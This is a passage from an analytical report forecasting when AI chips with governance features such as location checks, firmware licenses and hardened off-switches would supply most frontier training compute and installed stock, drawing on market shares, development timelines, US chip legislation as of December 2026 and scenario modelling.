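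Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A governed chip that shipped before then would go mostly into sites no larger than today's, or into extensions of them. The chip could still be used for frontier training. Astra's cluster was only about a third the size of the largest site in the spring of 2026, and the owner of a very large site may never use the whole site as a single training cluster.

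### Reinforcement learning and experiments

So far, "frontier training" has meant one large synchronized run, which describes pre-training, where a model learns to predict text and other data. Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

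In reinforcement learning, only the parameter updates need a tightly connected cluster. Generating the answers is inference, which separate copies of the model can do on separate problems at their own speed. Older or mixed chips can do this work if a group of them can hold the model and receive updated parameters regularly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, because so much of it is inference.

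Chipmakers have begun to design for this division. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes two separate chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Google Cloud says that pre-training, post-training (which includes reinforcement learning) and serving users now need different infrastructure. New chips are still faster at generating answers, and Thinking Machines Lab credited its GB300s with speeding up its reinforcement learning. Developers short of new chips have the most reason to use old ones for this work.

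If legacy chips generate answers that take up a fraction q of a run's compute, governed chips can supply at most 1 − q. If reinforcement learning takes half of the compute and generation accounts for four-fifths of that, legacy chips could do 40% of the work, leaving 60% for governed chips. If reinforcement learning took 70% instead, legacy chips could do 56%. Governed chips would then have to do some of the generation to supply a majority, even though they already made every change to the model's parameters.

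Whether that matters depends on the rule. An inspector checking how a developer changed a model's parameters mainly needs records from the cluster that made the changes. A treaty limiting the total compute used to create a model also has to count the compute used for generation, which an owner could hide on legacy chips.

The final run is also a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over periods between mid-2024 and late 2025. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (model-generated training material) and models the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending, because developers keep the chips busier during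 them.

Many experiments fit on modest clusters, and models can write synthetic data on almost any chip with enough memory. A rule that covered all research compute would therefore require governed chips to spread much further. If the final run used a fraction x of research compute and ran entirely on governed chips, those chips would also have to do (0.5 − x) / (1 − x) of the remaining work to reach half of all research compute. That share is 45% at OpenAI's ratio and 35% at MiniMax's.

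By contrast, if a rule covered only the final run, one cluster of governed chips could be enough for a governed majority. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at fourfold annual growth it would have had about 3.4 million by mid-2026. Astra's cluster was about 7% of that mid-2026 total.

### Training across several sites

A developer can also split one training run across several data centers. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way, with TPU v4 chips at every site. A developer could therefore pool legacy chips when no single site has enough of them, but mixing chip generations would still be difficult.

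Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues developed at Google, also addresses that difficulty. It divides the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own data. Each group trains without waiting for the others and regularly sends pieces of its parameters to a central program. The program merges the pieces, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and returns the result. It can proceed with only one group's contribution but waits briefly for others when there is time. The groups need about a hundredth of the communication capacity of conventional training, so they can be far apart.

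Douillard and colleagues tested a mix of chips, with four groups on TPU v5p and four on another TPU type (v5e in the paper's text, v6e in a table). The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added random differences in speed. When the program waited for every group, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it never waited, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With a brief wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the image score recovered to 37.0, while the average on text tests was slightly higher than when the program waited for every group.

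That model had only 2 billion parameters, and the largest in the study had 9 billion, far fewer than a frontier model. Epoch says training across separate campuses is uncommon and has been demonstrated only below the frontier. The speed gap between chips was also much smaller than the threefold gap between Hopper and Blackwell, although a developer could compensate by putting more old chips in each group.

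Developers might adopt the method for reasons unrelated to old chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, conventional training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure did useful work 58% of the time. Training with eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time. Once a developer has such a system, adding older chips is much easier. In another experiment, doubling the number of groups for part of a run cut the training time by 25%, while the same addition to conventional training saved no time.

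When a run mixes governed and legacy chips, the governed share depends on how much of each the developer uses. A run on 250,000 H100-equivalents of governed chips would be entirely governed, but adding 400,000 H100-equivalents of legacy chips would lower the share to 38%. If the developer used its whole fleet, governed chips would need to make up half of the fleet to provide half of the run's compute.

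For a fast-growing developer, this may not delay the crossover. Suppose its fleet grows fourfold a year, it retires no chips, and the governed share of its deliveries rises from zero to 100% over the first year. Using the same method as the share formula, governed chips pass half of the fleet after about 13 months, which is roughly how long it took for the first frontier models trained on the H100 and Blackwell to appear. In the earlier example, where the fleet grew 2.5 times a year, the crossover took 15.5 months. If growth slowed much further or coverage stayed low, a developer that mixed generations could still have mostly legacy chips for years after its newest cluster was fully governed.

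## When governed chips could first ship, and what share of new chips they would be

The crossover times above count from the day the first governed chips ship. For simple location checks, that day has passed, since some chips already run Nvidia's monitoring software. A circuit that could resist a government with physical access to the chip would probably not ship before the second half of 2029, even if chipmakers started work on it today. A rule covering every US chip designer would reach about 95% of new computing power, but the measures closest to becoming law in December 2026 apply only to chips abroad, which are probably about a quarter of the total.

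### How long the features take to develop

The 2024 CNAS report is still the usual starting point for estimating development times. It distinguishes three settings by how hard a chip's owner would try to defeat the feature: minimally adversarial, covertly adversarial and openly adversarial. A covert adversary cheats only if it can hide the cheating, while an open one cheats even if it will be detected.

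CNAS proposes strengthening chip protections in stages as the threat grows. The first stage is firmware licenses for exports. Chips would then be made tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open or alter them leaves permanent traces, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would be tamper-proof, reducing the need for inspections.

CNAS expects developing and deploying governed chips to take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. Much of the required circuitry already exists in commercial chips, and CNAS thinks moderate effort could fill most of the gaps. Protecting this circuitry from a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip is harder, and CNAS estimates it would take leading firms 18 months to four years of involved technical work.

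That estimate covers the time the work would take once the firms begin. If they had begun when the report was published, they would have finished between mid-2025 and January 2028. But Nvidia, the largest of those firms, still disavows kill switches and tracking hardware. If the firms began in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on a forecasting blog, suggests subtracting about a year from CNAS's time estimates for the ideal solutions because of progress since 2024, but it calls this adjustment uncertain. CNAS gave no cost estimates and appears to have assumed that chip companies would lead the work, whereas outsiders have done most of the work on tamper protection so far. There is also little public information on how products from two of these outsiders, Tamper Sec and Earendil, rate by CNAS's security standards.

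The more ambitious designs remain proposals. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a "guarantee processor" that would sit on the device and make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Petrie published the embedded off-switch design five months later and intended it for upcoming generations of chips. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers and the lead time to large-scale deployment among the open problems.

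Location software is much further along. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not comment, but it later required some customers to use the software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

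Chipmakers have little commercial reason to start on the harder features without a rule or a reward. CNAS therefore suggested that the Commerce Department promise them access to export markets if they build in specified security features. The promise would cost no public money, and chipmakers would value it because they lose revenue to export controls.

### The production calendar

A finished governance feature still has to fit into a chip's development schedule. Architects first decide what the chip will contain. At the design freeze they stop accepting new functions, and engineers spend the following months simulating and laying out the circuits. They then send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The first samples, called first silicon, come back a few months later for testing before volume production begins. If engineers find a serious flaw, they may need new masks, the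 templates that print circuits onto wafers, and another round of samples.

Nvidia's recent chips give a rough idea of how long a new chip takes to go from fabrication to shipping. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that its Rubin chips were in fabrication, and it was shipping them by October 2026, about 14 months later. The previous generation, Blackwell, needed a mask change in 2024 because too few of the chips on each wafer worked.

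Companies disclose less about the period before tape-out. If they freeze a chip's functions six to twelve months before tape-out, a new block takes 20 to 26 months from the freeze to first shipments. A block ready in December 2026 could then ship between August 2028 and February 2029.

In 2025 three chipmakers announced these dates for designs that had not shipped by late 2026:

| Maker | Design | Announced date |
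|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 |
| Nvidia | Feynman | 2028 |
| AMD | MI500 series | 2027 |
| Huawei | Ascend 960 | Late 2027 |
| Huawei | Ascend 970 | Late 2028 |

Google and Amazon, which design accelerators mainly for their own data centers, announce less in advance.

On this calendar, Nvidia's and AMD's designs for 2027 are already closed to new circuits. The rumored delay of Nvidia's Kyber rack to 2028 would not reopen them, because the rack can be delayed without changing the chip inside it. Feynman is the earliest Nvidia generation that could still include a new circuit block, and only if the block is small and nearly finished and Feynman ships late in the year.

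No hardened block is nearly finished. If CNAS's 18 months of development ended at tape-out, the first chips would ship about 14 months later, in August 2029. With four years of development, they would ship in early 2032, or early 2031 with the one-year reduction. These dates assume that the work lines up with a chip's schedule. Nvidia introduces a new generation or an upgraded version about once a year, so a feature that narrowly misses one design freeze would be delayed by about a year.

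| Feature | What it has to wait for | Earliest date if work starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Owners to install it | Already in use |
| Firmware license | Months of development | 2027 |
| Small block that is already finished | The next open design | August 2028 to February 2029 |
| Hardened security, fast development | 18 months of work, then production | August 2029 |
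| Hardened security, slow development | Four years of work, then production | Early 2032 |

A reasonable central estimate for hardened security is 2030. It could arrive sooner outside the accelerator, because a maker can change an enclosure or a companion chip on the circuit board without waiting for a new GPU. CNAS notes that independent laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures for high-end chips. Such retrofits would be less secure than protection built into the accelerator.

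### The law in December 2026

No American law yet requires accelerators to have a governance feature. The closest thing is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

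The chip bill's backers have since tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it along with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed and reports that the full package could appear within days. If the president signs the package around the end of the year, the one-year deadline in the committee's version of the chip bill would fall around the end of 2027.

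The act's wording makes it unlikely to lead to new chip designs. An August 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls only for one that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. Both drafts limit the requirement to technology that is feasible on the date of enactment, so Commerce could hardly demand a circuit that no accelerator contains. A year is also shorter than the roughly 14 months Nvidia needed to get Rubin from fabrication to customers.

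Exporters may not need software, because Commerce could accept periodic audits of a buyer's site instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrive.

The two companion bills would not require new chip features either. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

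Separately, the Commerce Department issued rules in November to stop Chinese companies from evading export controls by renting chips in third countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Two weeks later Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of chips for Commerce audits, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

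| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Chips it applies to | On-chip feature required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Agreed for the defense bill, not yet law | Exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries | Not if Commerce accepts audits |
| AI Overwatch Act | Agreed for the defense bill, not yet law | Sales to China and other countries of concern | No |
| Commerce's remote-access rules | Issued in November | Exports to five countries | No |
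| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Company policy | Chips at non-US neoclouds | Software only |
| Foster's licensing bill | Planned | Advanced GPUs | Yes, a license to operate |

License conditions could make the voluntary software nearly mandatory. A vice president of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. A government can therefore get companies to activate a feature by making exports easier for those that use it, even if no law names the feature.

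No measure in the defense bill requires anyone to govern chips inside the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said the Chip Security Act aims to tag "any chip that leaves the United States". Foster's licensing plan is the most likely way to cover domestic chips, but it was still only a plan in mid-November.

China has objected to even the mildest features. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for chip tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The objection has little effect on coverage now because China legally receives so few advanced American chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion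 from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. China's objection would matter far more to a treaty, which would require China to accept governance features in Huawei's chips as well.

### Designers' shares and worldwide coverage

Nvidia accounted for about 62% of the new computing power sold worldwide in the year from October 2024, based on Epoch AI's sales estimates. Blackwell chips made up 49% of worldwide sales and 79% of Nvidia's sales, and 0.49 / 0.79 is about 0.62. The same calculation for the installed stock in September 2025 gives Nvidia 65%.

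Google's share of new compute has risen since then. Broadcom's TPU deliveries doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch's estimate. A world stock of 33 million in mid-2026, growing 2.5 times a year, implies total deliveries of about 6.8 million in the second quarter and 8.5 million in the third. Google's share would then have risen from about 15% to 24%. The increase rests on a single quarter and may not last, and the estimate of the world stock could be off by several million.

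| Designer | Share of new computing power | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Nvidia | 62% | Year from October 2024 |
| Google | 15% to 24% | Second and third quarters of 2026 |
| Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others | 14% to 23% | Remainder |

Amazon accounts for a substantial part of the remainder. Its Trainium2 chips at a single Indiana campus made up more than 2% of the world's installed stock at the end of 2025. The coverage estimates here assume that Huawei and other Chinese designers supply 5% of new computing power, so a rule for all US designers would cover 95%. If the Chinese share were 10%, coverage would be 90%, which would delay the crossover only slightly.

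The pending bills could raise or lower the Chinese share. A ban on Blackwell sales would leave Chinese buyers more dependent on Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines would limit how many chips could be made for Huawei.

**If only Nvidia complied**, coverage would be about 62%, close to the 50% below which governed chips would never become the majority. If Google's 2026 gain lasted and came entirely from Nvidia's share, that share would fall to about 53%. An Nvidia-only rule might cause such a shift, because customers who disliked the feature could buy TPUs instead.

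If the rule covered only exports, the governed share of new computing power would depend on how much is exported from the United States or shipped directly from Asian factories to other countries. Most AI computing power is in the United States. If a quarter of US designers' chips went elsewhere, the rule would cover about 24% of new computing power worldwide, and if 40% did, it would cover 38%. Governed chips could become the majority only if more than half of US designers' output went abroad.

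Nvidia's own requirement is even narrower, since it applies only to Nvidia chips bought by non-US neoclouds. If these companies buy a third of the Nvidia chips that go abroad, the requirement would cover about 5% of new computing power.

### Coverage at the leading developers

Worldwide averages are a poor guide to frontier training because each leading developer has its own mix of suppliers. OpenAI trained its known frontier models on Nvidia chips, so an Nvidia-only rule would have covered nearly all of that training. The covered share may fall by the time hardened features ship, since OpenAI has ordered AMD accelerators and is designing its own chip with Broadcom. The same rule would cover almost none of Google's training, because Google trains Gemini on TPUs.

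Anthropic is in between. Its Indiana campus has Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, and Colossus 1 has Nvidia chips equivalent to another 280,000, so Nvidia supplies 36% of the two sites' combined computing power. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs, so Nvidia's share of its whole fleet could be lower.

| Chips covered | World | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia chips | 62% | Nearly all | About a third | Almost none |
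| All US-designed chips | 95% | All | All | All |
| Exported US-designed chips | 24% | Little | Little | Little |

If these three developers each did a third of frontier training, an Nvidia-only rule would cover about 45% of it, compared with 62% for the world. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI, which rely mostly on Nvidia, and weighting all five equally would raise the figure to about 67%. Whether an Nvidia-only rule would cover a majority of frontier training therefore depends on which companies count as frontier developers and how much each one trains.

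An export rule would miss almost all of these companies' largest runs, because every site in Epoch's series of record holders, from Colossus 1 to the planned Hyperion, is in the United States. A rule for all US designers would cover a larger share of these companies' chips than of the world's, because the chips it would miss are almost all in China.

### From shipped to active

The coverage figures so far assume that every chip shipped with a feature uses it. Fleet Intelligence is the best evidence of how far actual use can fall short. The free software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin. Nvidia had sold 7 million compatible chips outside China by October 2025 and has sold millions more since, so after about a year of voluntary use, the software was active on roughly 1% of the chips that could run it.

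Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence mainly for monitoring fleet health, so the 1% figure partly reflects how many customers wanted another monitoring tool. The new requirement for neoclouds should raise that figure. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed the software to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

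Effective coverage is the share of new computing power that ships with the feature multiplied by the fraction of it on which the feature is active. Under an Nvidia-only rule, 62% of new computing power would ship with the feature, so owners would have to activate it on more than 81% of those chips for effective coverage to reach a majority. If the rule included all US designers, activation on 53% would be enough. If 1% of owners turn on a voluntary feature, effective coverage stays far below a majority no matter how many chips contain it.

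The share of chips with an active governance feature depends largely on the feature's design. Owners have to install location software, and they can fail to do so or remove it later. Petrie's off-switch, by contrast, stops a chip from working without a valid license, so every chip in use must have the feature active. This also makes the off-switch much harder to introduce, because any failure in the licensing system would stop paying customers' work.

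An export rule could also leave American data centers with many chips whose governance features are inactive. Separate designs for domestic and foreign customers cost money, so designers might build a hardware feature into every chip and activate it only on exports, although Nvidia has made special versions for China before. The feature would then be present on 95% of new computing power but active on only 24%, and the date of a domestic activation order would matter more than the date of the first shipment.

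## Forecasts of when governed chips become the majority

If every US designer had to include a hardened governance feature from mid-2030, governed chips would probably supply most frontier training compute and make up most of the installed stock in 2032. A firmware license could bring this forward to early 2029, but skilled owners might defeat it. Most published forecasts give later dates, partly because two of them overstate how long new chips take to provide more compute than old ones.

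### Published forecasts

The most detailed published forecast is the forecasting-blog essay that subtracted a year from CNAS's development times. It allows three to seven years from early 2026 to develop fully tamper-proof chips, and another three to five to replace the chips in major data centers. That puts wide deployment between 2032 and 2037.

The replacement time starts from a short calculation. The essay assumes that major data centers mostly use chips from the past four years and that the stock of computing power grows 1.65 times a year. A stock x therefore grows to x · 1.65^4 in four years. If every chip made after that is governed, governed chips match the old stock in year y, when

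x · 1.65^y − x · 1.65^4 = x · 1.65^4.

Dividing by x · 1.65^4 leaves 1.65^(y − 4) = 2, so y − 4 = ln 2 / ln 1.65, or 1.38 years. The four-year assumption cancels out, and the answer is the time the stock takes to double. This is how long governed chips would take to match ungoverned ones if every new chip were governed and no chips were retired, although the essay describes it as the time until all old compute has been replaced.

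The growth rate of 1.65 comes from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress. It is the yearly growth in chip production, measured by total chip area. Chips also become about 1.35 times as powerful per unit of area each year, so Dean expects the stock of computing power to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. The essay treated the growth in chip production as the growth in computing power.

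| Annual growth | What grows at this rate | Time to match the old stock |
|---|---|---:|
| 1.65 times | Chip area produced (Dean) | 16.6 months |
| 2.25 times | Stock of computing power (Dean) | 10.3 months |
| 2.5 times | Quarterly deliveries since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 9.1 months |
| 2.6 times | Computing capacity, year to mid-2026 (Epoch AI) | 8.7 months |

Dean's forecast has been slightly low so far. Dean predicted a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's figures imply about 21 million.

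The essay raises its estimate from 1.4 years to between three and five because production might slow while chipmakers add the feature, and delivery and installation take time. The longer range fits near-complete replacement better than a bare majority. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year and no chips are retired, legacy chips would make up 6% of it after three years and 1% after five. If it grows 1.65 times a year, they would make up 22% and 8%.

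Growth may still slow to the essay's figure. Dean expects limits on wafer production to cut growth in chip output to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. If chips kept improving at the same rate as before, computing power would then grow about 1.7 times a year and double every 16 months.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would displace older ones from frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. By their own rough estimate, changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier.

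The second range matches the two median frontier lifespans that Epoch AI found, but Petrie and Aarne count from the launch of the new generation, while Epoch counts from the release of the old one. A legacy design with a 3.9-year lifespan would have about 19 to 32 months left when governed chips ship, so the total wait falls to between 2.6 and 6.7 years.

Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years for firmware or retrofitted parts, provided the parts are easy to integrate with current hardware. Otherwise, deployment has to wait for chip designers to include the feature themselves. Even a retrofit program would work mostly on new machines. If deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips not yet made will make up about 84% of the stock two years from now.

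| Forecast | Endpoint | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog essay, tamper-proof chips | Wide deployment | 6 to 12 years from early 2026 | 2032 to 2037 |
| Blog essay, tamper-evident retrofits | Wide deployment | 3 to 8 years from early 2026 | 2029 to 2033 |
| Petrie and Aarne, built-in hardware | Older chips leave frontier development | 3.7 to 7.9 years from start of work | August 2030 to late 2034 if work starts now |
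| Petrie and Aarne, firmware or retrofits | Deployment | 2 to 4 years from start of work | Late 2028 to late 2030 if work starts now |

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies plan to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still run on that hardware. A feature that first ships in 2030 would come too late for nearly all of that construction.

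According to Epoch AI, new flagship chips have come to account for most existing compute within three years of their release. If governed chips first ship in mid-2030 and sell as well as past flagships did, they would make up most existing compute by mid-2033.

### Building the dates

None of these forecasts gives separate dates for the two crossovers, so the dates below are original calculations. In the base case, all US designers must include a hardened, always-active feature like Petrie's embedded off-switch.

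| Input | Installed stock | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| First shipments | July 2030 | July 2030 |
| Ramp | One year, in a straight line | One year, in a straight line |
| Coverage after the ramp | 95% | 100% |
| Annual growth | 2.5 times (world deliveries) | 3 times (developers' fleets) |
| Service life | Six years | Unlimited |
| Added delay | Three months | Five months |

The most likely year for hardened security seemed to be 2030, and July is its midpoint. By then Nvidia should be shipping a later generation than Feynman, its 2028 design.

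The ramp is based on Nvidia's last two chip transitions. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Hopper supplied 8% of the computing power Nvidia sold in Hopper's first quarter, then 42%, 70% and 87% in the next three. Blackwell started at 41%, then reached 77%, 87% and 95%. Older designs therefore averaged about 50% of the computing power sold over Hopper's first year and 25% over Blackwell's. A straight-line ramp would give the same averages if it took 12 months for Hopper and six for Blackwell. The base case uses 12 months because several companies would have to change their designs, and some would be late.

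Coverage follows the earlier estimates for a rule on all US designers. The 5% left to Chinese designers allows for some growth, since Epoch estimates that Huawei supplied about 3% of new computing power in the third quarter of 2025.

Developers' fleets have been growing faster than the world's stock of computing power, but they cannot do so indefinitely. OpenAI had about 8% of that stock at the end of 2025. If its fleet kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, it would have more than half by the end of 2029. Epoch AI already sees signs of slower growth. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. The base case therefore assumes developers' fleets grow threefold a year.

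A ramp changes the share formula slightly. With g for the continuous growth rate, R for the length of the ramp, L for service life and p for coverage after the ramp, the time from first shipments to crossover is

T = (1/g) · ln[K / (1 − D/2p)], where K = (e^(gR) − 1)/(gR) and D = 1 − e^(−gL).

This holds when T is longer than the ramp and shorter than the service life. For the installed stock, g is 0.916, K is 1.637 and D is 0.996, which gives 16.2 months. Installation adds three months, for a total of about 19.

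For frontier training, the formula gives 14.1 months until governed chips make up half of a developer's fleet. The calculation assumes no chips are retired, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts and keeps them for years. Adding five months, based on past transitions, again brings the total to 19 months. A fleet that grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, would have been half new chips after 13 months, but the H100 and Blackwell took between 13 and 22 months to supply most of the compute behind published frontier models. The added five months puts the estimate near the middle of that range.

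### Five scenarios

| Case | First shipments | Ramp | Coverage (stock / frontier) | Annual growth (stock / frontier) | Frontier crossover | Stock crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mandate, firmware license | January 2028 | 3 months | 95% / 100% | 2.5 / 3 times | March 2029 | March 2029 |
| Fast mandate, hardened feature | August 2029 | 1 year | 95% / 100% | 2.5 / 3 times | March 2031 | March 2031 |
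| Later generation (base case) | July 2030 | 1 year | 95% / 100% | 2.5 / 3 times | February 2032 | February 2032 |
| Nvidia alone | July 2030 | 1 year | 62% / 67% | 2.5 / 3 times | September 2032 | January 2033 |
| Slow growth | July 2030 | 1 year | 95% / 100% | 1.5 / 1.8 times from 2028 | July 2032 | November 2032 |

Every case uses the same service life and added delays. The dates include months so that readers can compare cases, but each date is uncertain by at least a year.

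The two crossovers coincide in the first three cases because the delay from training and testing offsets the faster turnover of developers' fleets. The frontier dates are when models are published. If a run starts about eight months before release, as GPT-6 Astra's may have, developers in the base case would be starting most of their frontier training on governed chips by mid-2031.

The **firmware license** has a short ramp because makers can load new firmware onto every design in production. For this forecast to hold, a law would have to pass in 2027 and take effect at the start of 2028, but no bill now before Congress requires such a license. If regulators accepted the same update on existing chips, they would not have to wait for new governed chips to become the majority.

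The dates for Nvidia alone are sensitive to its market share and to which developers are counted. If Nvidia's share of new computing power fell to 53%, the stock crossover would move from January 2033 to May 2034. The frontier date uses the average for five leading developers, and there would be no frontier crossover if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were counted. Dean expects leading developers to design more of their own chips, which would lower Nvidia's share further.

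**Slow growth** is at least as plausible as the base case. Flat spending on chips would be enough to cause it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that annual growth in global AI compute will slow from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031. It attributes the slowdown to supply limits, mainly in the lithography machines that print advanced chips.

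That forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which leaves out efficiency gains. If chips do 40% more work per watt each year, 1.25-fold annual growth in gigawatts means 1.75-fold annual growth in computing power. If growth in deliveries slowed to that rate as early as 2028, the stock crossover would come in July 2032, five months later than in the base case.

The base case's growth rate also seems optimistic given the power figures. Europe 2031 puts AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Growth of 2.5 times a year until mid-2030 would require about 410 gigawatts, even with the same efficiency gains, but Europe 2031 forecasts only about 370 gigawatts by 2031.

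Either way, if all US designers begin shipping a hardened feature in mid-2030, chips with that feature would reach both majorities in 2032. Slower growth would push this to late in the year.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and shows how many months each crossover moves from February 2032.

| Input | Range tested | Frontier shift | Stock shift |
|---|---|---:|---:|
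| First shipments | August 2029 to February 2032 | −11 to +19 | −11 to +19 |
| Coverage | Nvidia alone instead of all US designers | +7 | +12 |
| Growth from 2028 | Stock: 3.3 to 1.5 times; frontier: 4 to 1.8 times | −1 to +5 | −2 to +9 |
| Ramp | Six months to two years | −3 to +7 | −3 to +7 |
| Added delay | Stock: one to six months; frontier: none to nine months | −5 to +4 | −2 to +3 |
| Service life | Three years to unlimited | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

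The start date matters most for both crossovers, with a range of 30 months, and service life matters least. For the stock, coverage comes second, followed by growth and the ramp, which are almost tied. For frontier training, the ramp comes second, followed by the delay before publication, coverage and growth.

Coverage is the only input in the table that can prevent a crossover altogether. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so a rule that applied only to exports could cover at most 28% of new computing power and would prevent a crossover. If owners turned the feature on in only 70% of the chips that had it, the stock crossover would come about eight months later.

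The wide range for the start date is justified. The forecasting-blog essay gives a 50% chance that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, and only about 15% if governments do not push for it. The 50% estimate fits a central date of 2030 reasonably well, although it includes tamper-evident products that would be too weak for some treaties. The 15% estimate suggests that the feature could arrive much later than February 2032 without that push.

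Changing one assumption at a time can understate their combined effect. Nvidia-only coverage delays the stock crossover by 12 months and slow growth delays it by nine months, but together they delay it by 29 months, to July 2034. In that combined case, a chip life of three years instead of six would move the crossover about 15 months earlier. Useful life therefore has little effect on the crossover only if growth is fast and coverage is broad.

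In the base case, US designers stop making legacy chips in July 2031, when the ramp ends. The last of those chips would retire in mid-2034 if their useful life is three years, or in mid-2037 if it is six.

### What could break the model

Buyers who dislike the feature could stockpile legacy chips before a mandate, and they would have years of warning because hardened features take so long to develop. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat such stockpiles and secret production of ungoverned chips as among the main ways to get around a treaty.

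The effect on the crossover would nonetheless be small. If makers produced an extra three months' worth of legacy chips just before the base-case start date, the stock crossover would come one month later. If buyers instead brought forward six months' worth of purchases, buying legacy chips in place of governed ones they would have bought later, the crossover would come about three months later. Both quantities of chips are based on the delivery rate on the start date. Chips in a warehouse would not count toward the installed stock until someone installed them.

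Limited production and the cost of holding chips would also discourage stockpiling. When performance per dollar improves 49% a year, the money spent on a stored chip would buy about 1.5 times as much computing power a year later. That loss would deter most companies, but perhaps not a government that wanted computing power nobody else could monitor.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on makers' records, followed by a registry, random inspections and, where possible, recalls to retrofit the chips. Concentrated ownership would make this easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. A census would not change the date when governed chips become the majority, but it would make a hidden stockpile harder to build.

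Developers might also keep legacy clusters for sensitive runs, such as military work or research they do not want an inspector to see. That would delay the frontier crossover without affecting the stock. If developers deliberately kept 20% of frontier training on legacy chips, the frontier crossover would come about three months later, and if they kept 50% or more, it would not happen.

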